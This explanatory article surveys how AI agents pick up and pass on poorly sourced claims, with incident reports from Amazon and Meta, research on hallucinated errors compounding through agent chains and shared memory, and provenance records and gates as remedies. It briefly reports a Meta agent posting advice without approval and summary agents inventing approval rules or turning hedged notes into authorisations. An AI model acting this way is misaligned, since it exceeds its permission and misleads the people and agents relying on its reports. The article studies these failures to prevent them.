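# Keeping claims with unsupported, stale, conflicting or duplicated sources out of AI agents' decisions

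## What makes a claim unfit for a decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as looking things up, writing to people or other programs, changing files and placing orders. It chooses actions based on claims it has picked up from documents, databases, its own stored notes and other agents. Many of those claims are poorly supported. Some have no source that backs them up. Others rely on a source that is out of date, on one of two sources that disagree, or on a single source that people have copied until it looks like several. Engineers try to catch such claims by recording where each one came from, checking it against its source, and blocking any action that depends on a claim that fails the check.

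A case came to light in March 2026, after the retailer Amazon had suffered several outages of its website and shopping app within about a week. Reporters had tied the outages to the company's use of AI. In a blog post replying to them, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools at all, and that in this one an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". None of the incidents, the company added, involved code that an AI had written. (An internal wiki is a set of pages that employees write and edit for each other. Often nobody has the job of correcting a page when the system it describes changes.)

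Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon staff had described in internal briefings a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning damage that spreads well beyond the thing someone changed, and had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the meeting document before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. Roytburg also cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell conceded that good practice for generative AI was not yet fully established and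 promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Part of this disagreement is about what caused the incident. In its post, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. But the same post also mentions the wiki, so by Amazon's own account the incident involved an outdated page, a tool that drew a wrong conclusion from it, an engineer who acted on that conclusion, and a system that let the mistake spread. Amazon blames the last two. That is defensible in an incident review, but it leaves the first two unaddressed.

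It is also unclear which outage this was. The worst one lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment". Roytburg's headline attributes the website crashes to the old wiki, and Amazon's post does not identify the incident. The two explanations could both be right, since an engineer can follow bad advice while deploying code, but neither account establishes that the wiki contributed to the six-hour outage.

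Meta had a similar accident the same month. Futurism, citing The Information, reports that an engineer there asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and that the accident would not have happened if the engineer who took the advice had known better or made other checks.

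### Agents, claims and evidence

A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine, a database query or a payment form. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the output is a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input text (its context), and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.

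The model receives all its evidence in one long text, where a figure from the company's accounts and a figure from a stranger's email look alike unless somebody has labelled them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes this mixture as user requests, tool outputs, retrieved records, memory and untrusted text, and notes that evidence can be relevant to a decision without having the authority to settle it. An agent can even take the correct action based on evidence it should not have relied on. The paper's main test changes only the authority of the source and keeps the task, the statement, its position in the context and the policy fixed. An agent that ignores where a statement came from would act the same way in both versions.

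A claim is one statement that somebody can check on its own, such as "the certificate is valid". "The certificate is valid and covers both factories" is two claims, and it helps to separate them because a source may support the first without mentioning the second. A source is whatever the claim comes from, such as a document, a database record, a measurement, a message or the output of a tool. Evidence is the particular passage, value or result in the source that someone offers in support of the claim. If the source is a forty-page audit report, the evidence might be the line on page 31 that gives the expiry date. People often cite the report without identifying the line, and sometimes the report contains no such line.

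Provenance is the record of which sources and processing steps a claim came from. In the Amazon case, it would have included the wiki page, the date of its last edit, and the fact that the tool had inferred the advice instead of copying it from the page. It is unclear from Amazon's post whether the engineer could see any of this. Provenance matters as much for an agent's own notes as for outside documents. *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production*, guidance from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that an agent's memory may contain items written by another agent. It recommends recording who wrote each item and when, then verifying that any linked files still match the versions the writer used. Provenance matters most for claims that have passed through several agents, since errors can grow at each step.

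How much checking a claim deserves depends on the consequences of the decision it supports. A consequential decision is an action that is hard or impossible to reverse, or that materially affects someone's money, health, rights or safety. Signing a contract and opening access to customer data both qualify, while drafting an email that a person will read before sending usually does not. The definition applies whether an agent or a person carries out the action. In the Meta accident, the agent only posted text and changed no system itself. "It just needed a human to trust its output," Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A developer who guarded only the agent's own tools would have missed the human's decision to act on that text.

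### Four defects

A claim is unsupported if its cited evidence is missing or does not establish it. Missing evidence, such as a dead link or a page with nothing on the subject, is easier to spot. More often, the evidence is on the right subject but is not enough to establish the claim. For example, an agent might report that a medicine is safe for children and cite the manufacturer's leaflet, which covers trials in adults only. The claim is unsupported even if the leaflet is accurate and the medicine is safe for children.

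A claim is stale if its evidence is too old for the decision, or if a newer record has replaced that evidence and no longer supports the claim. For example, an agent uses the summer timetable to tell a traveller that the last bus leaves at 23:40, but the winter timetable, in force since October, lists the last bus at 22:50. If the winter timetable had kept the 23:40 bus, the summer timetable would still be out of date, but the claim would not be stale because the new timetable would support it. How old is too old depends on how the evidence is used. Last year's survey is recent enough for the height of a building but too old for the number of people in it.

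Sources conflict when two or more current sources give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, a clinic's booking system lists a patient's appointment at nine o'clock, but the confirmation letter the clinic sent the same morning says ten. There would be no conflict if the letter dated from before a rebooking, because the newer record would settle the matter. There would also be no conflict if the letter gave the time of a blood test and the system gave the time of a consultation, because they could both be right.

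A claim can also be unfit for a decision because its sources are duplicated, meaning that they copy, summarise or rewrite the same original. That original is the source root, and sources are independent only if they share no root. For example, in coverage of the Amazon outages, Rogelberg's article and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* both reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes. Both took the report from the Financial Times, which got it from inside Amazon. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, presents the extra reviews as fact. A program that counted articles would rate the claim as well confirmed, even though the articles repeat a single leak and Amazon denies the claim.

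Copied sources become a problem when a decision requires independent confirmation and an agent mistakes the copies for it. Copying does no harm by itself, and many sound claims need only one good source.

A claim can have more than one of these defects at once. For example, three articles may repeat a figure from the same two-year-old report. Passing one check also doesn't show that a claim will pass the others. The claim about the 23:40 bus matches its source word for word, but the source is a timetable that no longer applies.

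### Usable and true are different things

A claim is unusable for a given decision when the checks will not accept it as a basis for that decision, and they attach the reason. This depends on both the evidence on hand and the decision. A claim with any of the four defects may still be true.

The headline that blamed Amazon's crashes on an old wiki page may be true, but it is unsupported. Amazon has confirmed bad advice from a wiki in one unnamed incident, which is not enough to attribute the six-hour outage to it, so anyone making a financial decision that depends on the claim should treat it as unsupported. A claim can also pass every check and still be false. Suppose a company's bank statement from this morning shows 50,000 euros available. The statement comes directly from the bank, it is hours old, and nothing contradicts it. But a court froze the account an hour ago and the bank has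 yet to post the change, so the company cannot spend the money.

An agent, or a program that supervises it, usually cannot check directly whether a claim is true, because it has no access to the facts except through more records. It cannot visit a supplier's factory, for example. It can establish that a claim has evidence, that the evidence supports it, that no newer information has replaced it, that no current source contradicts it, and that apparently separate confirmations are independent. A decision based on claims that pass these checks can still go wrong, but it will hopefully do so less often, and somebody can find out why afterwards.

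When the evidence for a claim fails a check, an agent may conclude only that it doesn't know whether the claim is true. If the evidence for "the certificate is valid" fails, for example, the agent should not record that the certificate is invalid. That would be a new claim with no evidence behind it, and another agent might later read it.

The same claim can be usable for one purpose and unusable for another. AAIF suggests labelling each stored item to show whether the surrounding program may use it to guide an answer or to authorise a change to a system. A half-confirmed delivery figure is good enough for a list of suppliers to telephone, but may not be for a contract worth hundreds of thousands. In that case the claim should be refused by a gate, a program outside the model that allows an action only if the claims behind it pass its checks. One reason to put the gate outside the model is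 that telling the model to be careful only partly works. In tests by Shub Argha that AAIF cites, a warning about trust at the start of the context cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

### A purchasing decision

To see how the checks work together, suppose a company uses an agent to buy components. On day 100, the agent must decide whether to sign a 400,000-euro contract with a supplier. The contract requires on-time delivery of at least 90%. Signing would bind the company, so the decision is consequential by any definition.

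The agent has gathered five claims, A to E, each with a citation. A reader who looked only at the claims would conclude that the supplier is punctual, certified and solvent, offers a good price, and has the capacity to fill the order.

| Claim | Evidence the agent cites | What a closer look turns up |
|---|---|---|
| A. On-time delivery is 97% | A report of day 10 | A report of day 95 puts the figure at 88% |
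| B. The safety certificate is valid | A page about the supplier's certification | According to the page, the supplier has applied for certification; it contains nothing more on the matter |
| C. The supplier is financially sound | Three news articles | All three rewrite one press release |
| D. The unit price is 41 euros | The supplier's current quote | The company's purchasing system, equally current, has 46 euros |
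| E. The supplier has the monthly capacity the contract needs | The company's own inspection of day 90 | Nothing further |

A rule that every claim must have a source would let all five through. Finding the entries in the last column takes some work. Somebody has to search for later reports, read the certification page, compare the three articles, and query a second system about the price. The stakes also differ. The two delivery figures fall on either side of the 90% that the contract requires, and the two prices differ by five euros per unit, or about 12%.

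On day 100 the agent has only the information in the table, even if the supplier's certificate came through on day 99 and the press release is entirely accurate.

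## How unverified claims change as agents pass them on

In the purchasing example, one agent collected all five claims and could still reopen the cited pages when it made its decision. Many companies divide such work among several agents, each starting from the previous agent's output. After a few of these handoffs, an agent may be working from text that has lost its sources and changed in meaning.

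Suppose the company has four agents vet the supplier. The first reads the page about certification and writes, "According to its website, the supplier has applied for the safety certificate." The second condenses notes on a dozen suppliers and writes "safety certification under way". The third compares the candidates and writes that certification is not a concern for this supplier. The fourth drafts the recommendation and describes "a certified supplier". Each version is a passable paraphrase of the one before it, but together the changes turn an application into a certificate.

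### How a guess becomes an accepted fact

When agents pass a claim on, its source is usually the first thing lost. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes chains in which each agent receives only the text the previous agent wrote, without the original documents or any record of where the statements came from. Such an agent can detect that two statements contradict each other, but it can't find out that both are wrong. In the example, the only provenance was "according to its website", and the second agent cut it to save space.

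Hedges disappear in the same way, because a summary has to be short and a word like "unverified" looks expendable. In an experiment reported in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), one small model summarised notes that carried an "unverified" marker, a second compressed the summary for storage, and a third used what was left to decide whether to approve a request. With the marker intact, the deciding models approved almost none of the risky requests. After the summary and compression, they approved 57% to 81% of them, depending on the model. The first two models had often cut the note down to a statement that somebody had authorised the action.

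The marker was a crude safeguard because it made the deciding models more cautious overall without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones. With it in place, they also turned down many safe requests, and one model turned down all of them. The chain also changed the length and tone of the notes, so the missing marker may not explain the whole rise.

A confidence score is shorter than a hedge and easier to pass on, but it leaves out what the doubt was about. As *LProp* (2026) points out, a bare score omits the alternatives that were still open, which the next agent needs to revise the judgment later. "Certification: 60% confident" could mean that the page was ambiguous or that the application might fail.

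Handoffs can also change what an agent is allowed or required to do. An agent that works for a long time hands off to itself. When its context fills up, it writes a summary, the program discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. The next instance of the agent reads the summary as its own notes, and often no person reads it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives an example in which somebody had rejected an action and the agent's summary turned the rejection into a rule that such actions need approval, though the record contained no such rule. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), company policy requires a security review before an agent sends a summary to a vendor. The handoff preserves the fact that approval is missing, but no longer presents getting it as a strict requirement for sending.

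By this point the next agent has a plain statement with nothing attached to it, and builds on it. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks between agents, gives examples: an invented discount ends up in an invoice, and a wrong insurance amount becomes a payout that the contract doesn't allow, with a formal explanation. As *Maat* explains, later agents reuse earlier output, so one early error can produce several more. A common way to estimate the risk ignores this and multiplies the agents' success rates as if their mistakes were unrelated. For five agents that each get their step right 95% of the time, it gives about a 77% chance that the whole chain gets everything right.

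### Following one wrong figure

Singh and Pawar studied this process in financial reports containing hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. In their example, one agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold (what the company spent to make what it sold) as $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. A second agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. A third writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. A fourth approves the text as sound analysis without having seen any company filings.

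Singh and Pawar divide the process into four states, in which the error is a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative, and finally invisible. Anyone with the filings could have caught the error in seconds when it was a raw fact. Once it was part of a narrative, a checker would have to recognise that the story about supply chains rests on a percentage, work out which two figures produced it, and look up both.

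To measure how fast errors become hard to find, researchers built a chain of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer) and gave it 140 questions about real company filings. After the first agent finished, a program planted 346 errors in its output, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (Boeing's cost is off by only 12.8%, which is below that range, so it seems to be an illustration and not one of the 346.) OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the final report. The share flagged by a simple program that compared numbers against reference values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Neither method caught 23.7% of the errors in the final report.

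A stronger model catches more errors but still misses some. On the first agent's output, the best of the five models tested flagged 87.0% of the errors and the worst flagged 51.4%. Wrong percentages were easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, because a margin that jumps by ten points often looks absurd, while a wrong dollar amount can look reasonable to a model that has nothing to compare it with.

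Singh and Pawar then ran a similar chain three ways: with no checks, with a number-matching check on the final report, and with the same check after every handoff. The share of planted errors that survived in the final report was 60.7% without checks, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with checks at every handoff. The three handoff checks, in order, missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Singh and Pawar treat these figures as the chances that an error escapes at each stage. They conclude that nearly nine in ten errors are unrecoverable once they have become part of a narrative, and that this is why checking at the end barely helps.

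The figures don't quite support a miss rate of 89.3% for the last check, because that percentage appears to count all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only about 85 errors were still in the text when the writer finished, and the last check flagged about 37. If those 37 were all among the 85, the check missed a little over half of the remaining errors, which is still poor but well below 89.3%.

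A bigger problem with the end-check comparison is that the check could flag errors, but no agent came after it to correct them. The final report was therefore bound to contain about as many errors as it would have without a check, so the 2.3-point gap is almost useless for judging how many errors the check found. In the earlier test, the number-matching program still found 67.1% of the errors in the finished report. A company that held back every report its end check flagged would presumably do much better than 58.4%.

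Errors do get harder to find as they move along the chain, mostly in the early steps. The number-matching program's score fell 18.8 points when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations and another 8.1 when the writer turned those into prose, but it fell no further after that.

### When later agents correct earlier ones

Passing text along can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims, compared the claims with reference facts, also had a language model judge them, and combined the results into a score from 0 (well supported) to 1.

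The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's. A factor below 1 means the chain reduced the problem (attenuation), and a factor above 1 means the chain made it worse (amplification). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of about 0.64, compared with about 0.84 for two agents. Recovery is the share of unsupported claims that later agents correct. To measure it, Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next agent's answer. Across all handoffs, the next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened another 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse.

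It also deleted 11.4% of the claims, and in 3.8% of cases it spoiled or removed a correct claim. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score just as correcting it does. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that looked up documents before answering was more accurate than the chain, at 0.815, but had a worse hallucination score.

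Some of the improvement may come from the choice of models. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that the main runs always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected anything. But in a separate test that varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, lower than the 0.418 the same model averaged when it went first, so the chain itself probably reduces unsupported claims somewhat.

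These results are the opposite of Singh and Pawar's, and the set-up likely explains much of the difference. Jamshidi and colleagues gave each agent the original question and every earlier answer, and the questions were on subjects covered in the models' training. A model can use its training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but it can't do the same for claims about a supplier's delivery record or last quarter's costs, which are the kind a company's agents mostly handle.

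### Sending a record along with the claim

One remedy is to attach a claim's provenance to it, so that later agents can see what it rests on. Singh and Pawar did not test this. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried it on claims from FEVER, a public dataset for fact-checking against Wikipedia. They chose claims that the dataset marks as having too little evidence to support or refute, and passed each one through five agents in a row. They told each agent to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had anything to verify the claim with.

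They used five small open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Some chains used the same model in all five places, while the mixed chain used each model once, in the order listed. They ran every claim through the chains in two ways. In one, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other, each agent received a structured record of the claim, its support status, its source and evidence, and its history so far. They did this three times per claim, with a different random seed each time.

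Cao and Dou compared each output with the original claim using an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted an output as equivalent if it and the original supported each other, and as adding something if it supported the original but the original did not support it. They set the thresholds using 145 outputs that a language model had labelled, with a person correcting the labels.

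| Share of outputs | Text only, same model | Text only, mixed chain | With record, same model | With record, mixed chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent after the first agent | 74.73% | 93.53% | 98.07% | 100% |
| Equivalent after the fifth agent | 62.67% | 31.33% | 96.95% | 95.73% |
| Added to the claim, fifth agent | 14.67% | 28.93% | 0.49% | 0.67% |
| Contradicted the claim, fifth agent | 11.37% | 20.67% | 1.57% | 2.07% |
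| Lost the claim, fifth agent | 7.43% | 12.33% | 0.95% | 1.40% |

(A small remainder kept only part of the claim. The same-model columns are averages over the five models.)

Without a record, fewer than a third of the claims kept their meaning through the mixed chain, and about a fifth ended up contradicting the original. Most of the loss of meaning came at the fourth agent, Mistral, where the share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Cao and Dou caution that they used a single fixed order, so they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its place in the chain. The share of output content supported by neither the original claim nor the evidence also rose in the mixed chain, from 6% after the first agent to 59% after the fifth.

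With a record, hardly anything changed, perhaps partly because the agents had less to do. The record contained the claim as a separate field, and for the first three agents of the mixed chain the measured distance in meaning from the original was zero, which suggests that the models copied the field word for word. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the support status and how much from having a field to copy. It also doesn't test agents that must calculate or argue from a claim, as Singh and Pawar's analyst and writer had to.

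Preserving an unsupported claim is useful, but it doesn't verify the claim. In the supplier example, the last agent would have read "has applied for" along with a note about the evidence. Nothing in the method would have kept it from recommending the supplier anyway. Cao and Dou state that their framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them.

The agents also damaged the record. In the same-model chains, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs at each stage kept it complete. In the mixed chain, most models kept it almost perfectly, but Mistral scored only 64.60%. The fifth agent then scored 99.93%, but its output was compared only with the record it received, which may already have been damaged. A developer could avoid the problem by having an ordinary program store the record and attach it to the claim at each handoff, so that no model has to copy it.

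### One false entry, many readers

In a chain, an error reaches one agent at a time. Many systems also give their agents a shared memory that all of them can read and add to. If the fourth purchasing agent saves "certified supplier" there, the agents that handle payments, insurance and next year's renewal may all read it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested which rules for admitting claims to a shared memory keep false ones out. In each run, six agents worked for six rounds. Every round, they read the shared memory and any documents assigned to them, then proposed new claims. A rule then determined whether to admit each claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. At the end, another agent answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers ran 100 scenarios for each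 of four models: three small open ones and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They used only fictional content so that they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. In one scenario, two agents receive web pages that name different people as the new head of a county board. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record that confirms one of the names.

When the memory held one false entry and no true entry to contradict it, the answering agent repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. This was largely because its instructions described the memory as a store of "vetted beliefs" and told it to answer only from that memory, but agents in real systems are often in the same position. When the memory also held a true entry, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. The evidence for this protective effect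 comes from a single type of scenario, and the effect seemed to weaken as the number of false entries increased.

The rules differed a great deal in what they let through.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False answers | Correct answers, where a true one existed |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Admit if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
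| Ask a language model to judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require two sources that are not near-copies | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require a recent, authoritative source and no contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Checking that a cited source supports the claim did almost nothing, because the false claims came from documents that did support them. Requiring two distinct sources kept out most false claims but even more of the true ones. The best rule filtered by document type, admitting only claims from sources labelled as authoritative, but it depends on the labels being correct. When Li and colleagues labelled a reworded copy of a false document as an official record, the false answer came back in 70% of runs.

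They also tested Mem0, an existing memory system that merges duplicate entries. It mostly merged false claims into false entries already stored, which reduced duplication but did not make the memory more accurate.

Nearly all the false entries came from the documents, and they appeared early. In all but two of the runs that admitted any, the first appeared in round one or two. When the researchers stopped the Opus 5 agents from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed far fewer claims (2.2 per scenario instead of 8.3), but the number of false entries only fell from 28 to 27. Reading each other's entries had mainly led the agents to repeat what was already there. The store allowed entries to be withdrawn or replaced, but none of the rules used this feature, and all 1,695 false entries admitted across the experiments remained.

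### Where to put the checks

A developer can check claims when they first enter the system, at every handoff, or just before the decision. Some evidence supports each option, but no study here compares all three fairly.

Claims should be checked at entry because the source is still at hand and the claim is still in the form the source gave it. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and adding the two later handoff checks raised that only to 76.9%. But Singh and Pawar planted every error before the first check, so these figures don't cover mistakes that an agent makes later, such as a wrong calculation by the analyst. The results of Li and colleagues give a stronger reason to check claims before saving them to shared memory, since many agents read each entry and it may never be removed.

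An entry check can't catch changes made afterwards. The supplier's page states that the supplier has applied for certification, so the first agent's note would pass. The error enters when the second agent rewrites the note. Cao and Dou's mixed chain shows how much damage a single handoff in the middle can do. With checks at every handoff, only 16.2% of planted errors survived, and 68.6% of reports were free of them, compared with 20.0% for the end check. The checks flagged a correct value only once in 266 interventions. However, the reports scored lower for internal consistency, 3.93 out of 5 instead of 4.44, partly because agents often removed a wrong figure without adding the right one. The reports were scored without access to the sources, so they got no credit for accuracy.

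Those checks were also easy to make, since they compared numbers with known correct values. *Maat* argues for fixed rules at handoffs but acknowledges that they catch only violations that somebody has written a rule for. A rule can detect that an amount has changed or a field is missing, but it would be hard to write one that checks a statement like "certification is not a concern". It therefore makes sense to put most effort into the handoffs where an agent calculates, summarises or draws a conclusion, and less into those where it only passes text along.

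Singh and Pawar's result is weak evidence against checking at the end, because their end check couldn't correct or block anything. But a final check needs a way to trace claims to the original sources, which a polished report often doesn't provide. Having several agents vote on the report doesn't solve this, because agents that inherit the same faulty evidence can all repeat the same mistake, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. If a record links each claim to its evidence, a program can compare the finished wording with the source, however the agents in between have changed it.

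That last check would be hard to skip for a consequential decision, even where the earlier ones work well. The supplier's 97% delivery rate came from a day 10 report, and a check that day would have rightly passed it. The report giving a rate of 88% only appeared on day 95.

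## What to record with each claim

A checker can compare an agent's claim with its source only if someone has recorded the source. Agents mostly write paragraphs, so a program first has to split the text into claims and pick out the ones that matter to the decision.

### Splitting text into claims

Suppose the contract requires 800 units a month, and the inspectors who visited the supplier on day 90 reported that the factory could make 1,000 a month running two shifts. The purchasing agent writes, "The supplier can make 1,000 units a month and has applied for its safety certificate, so it meets our requirements." A checker that treats this as one claim may match the capacity figure to the inspection report and pass the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence gives three claims: the capacity figure, the certificate application, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The sentence also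 omits that the figure assumes two shifts, and with only one the supplier might not be able to make 800.

Splitting often loses qualifiers like that one. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The core statement, "France has a population of 64.5 million", omits the date and the territory covered. TriQua's method stores the core statement and attaches each qualifier as a separate field, so a checker can report that the year is wrong without rejecting the rest. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), generic splitting also tends to weaken wording about how certain a statement is and where it came from, such as the wording that distinguishes an application from a certificate in the purchasing example.

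Other claims stop making sense without the sentences around them. Nobody can check "They will update the policy next year" without knowing who "they" are and which year the writer meant. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that deals with such wording before it splits a sentence into claims. It first removes content that nobody could verify, then looks for phrases with more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both, or that each did one. If the context doesn't show which reading is right, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. When it adds a detail inferred from the context, it puts that detail in square brackets. A purchasing system should keep ambiguous sentences and mark them as unclear,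 because the agent may still act on them.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that a claim needs only the context that would change its verdict. The claim that "the court helped secure Bush's presidency" by halting the Florida recount is clear enough, since only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" needs more context if Smith was talking about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere. Missing context can also lead a checker to the right verdict from the wrong evidence. They give the example of "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about Donald Trump's immigration policies. A checker could confirm it with a page about a different Miller who designs buildings, and the claim record would then cite a source about the wrong person.

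It is also unclear when to stop splitting. As they point out, a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can eventually yield "California exists". *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested when splitting helps a checker, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Splitting raised the score by 0.06 on a dataset where each part came with its own evidence, but lowered it by 0.07 on one where the parts had no evidence of their own. It is therefore sensible to stop when a single passage could support or refute the whole claim. Even careful splitting is not guaranteed to preserve a claim's truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that would ensure this.

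The mistakes are fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages, most of them minor. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods and found that the original text supported between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims, depending on the method. VeriScore had the highest figure but captured only 56.1% of the checkable information. Claimify captured 87.6%, and the text supported 99.0% of its claims. For a gate, skipped claims are a worse problem than unsupported ones, because nobody checks them.

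### Which claims need a record

Even a short recommendation can contain dozens of claims, and most of them don't affect the decision. Only claims that would change the action if they were false need a record. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for agents that write code. It removes or changes one stored record, keeps everything else the same, and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, including its target or details, the record is "decision-critical".

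In the purchasing example, a program could change the delivery rate from 97% to 88%. The agent should then refuse to sign, so the delivery rate needs a record. If the program raised the unit price from 41 to 46 euros, the agent might still sign, but for a different amount, so the price needs a record too. The year the supplier was founded probably doesn't need one.

A language model's output varies from run to run, so the agent may change its plan by chance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and a developer can allow for it by repeating each comparison several times. Duplicates are harder to deal with. If two notes describe the supplier as certified, removing either one leaves the other, so the plan stays the same and both notes look unimportant. A program should therefore change at once all the notes that make the same claim. It should also replace the claim with its opposite instead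 of deleting it, since an agent may fill a gap with a guess.

The method can't find claims that nobody wrote down. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) uses the example of a user who tells an agent to cancel a reservation. The instruction presupposes that only one reservation fits, and a search that returns two disproves this. "Sign the supplier's contract" also presupposes that there is one current draft and that the company's lawyers have finished with it. A developer can list such assumptions once for each type of action and require a record for every assumption.

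### A minimal record

The record below is for claim E, that the supplier has the monthly capacity the contract needs. The version and page numbers are made up for the example.

| Field | Entry for claim E | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | "Running two shifts, the supplier can make at least the 800 units a month that the contract requires" | Checking the claim without the surrounding text |
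| Source and version | Factory inspection report, version 2, with a hash of the file; contract draft 4, also with a hash | Reopening exactly what the agent read |
| Location of evidence | Inspection report, page 6, output table; contract, clause 3 | Comparing the claim with a passage instead of a whole document |
| Date the fact held | Day 90 for the capacity, day 100 for the contract | Judging whether the evidence is too old |
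| Date retrieved | Day 100 | Knowing which records the agent could have seen |
| Steps and agents | Research agent copied both figures; a program compared them | Finding the step where an error entered |
| Claims it depends on | E1: the factory could make 1,000 units a month on day 90. E2: the contract requires 800 | Rechecking claim E when either one changes |
| Status | Unchecked | Letting the gate accept or refuse the claim |

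A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If someone edits the file, its new hash won't match the recorded one. A web address or file name doesn't show whether the contents have changed, since it can stay the same after an edit.

The record needs both the source's date and the retrieval date, because a recent download can contain old information. The agent may have fetched the delivery report behind claim A on day 100, but the report dates from day 10. With only the retrieval date, the 97% would look like a figure from day 100.

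Filling in the record also shows that no document contains claim E. The inspectors measured what the factory could make, the contract sets what the company needs, and a program inferred claim E from the two. If somebody later raises the order to 1,200 units a month, the inspection report will still be accurate, but claim E will be wrong. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an assistant's memory. The assistant has noted that the user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at three o'clock is therefore possible. When the user mentions a flight that afternoon, the assistant updates the first note but may keep the second and book the review.

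StateGraph, a system built by Wang and colleagues, has a language model judge whether each claim would still hold without a given premise. A claim that would fail has a strict dependency on that premise. If the premise turns out to be wrong, StateGraph withdraws the claim unless other evidence still supports it. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 cases they wrote themselves. Its F1 score for finding the affected claims was 6.9 points higher than a rival method's when the claims were one step from the change, and 26.0 points higher at three or more steps. The test was small and the researchers rebuilt the rival method themselves, but it makes sense that explicit links help most in long chains.

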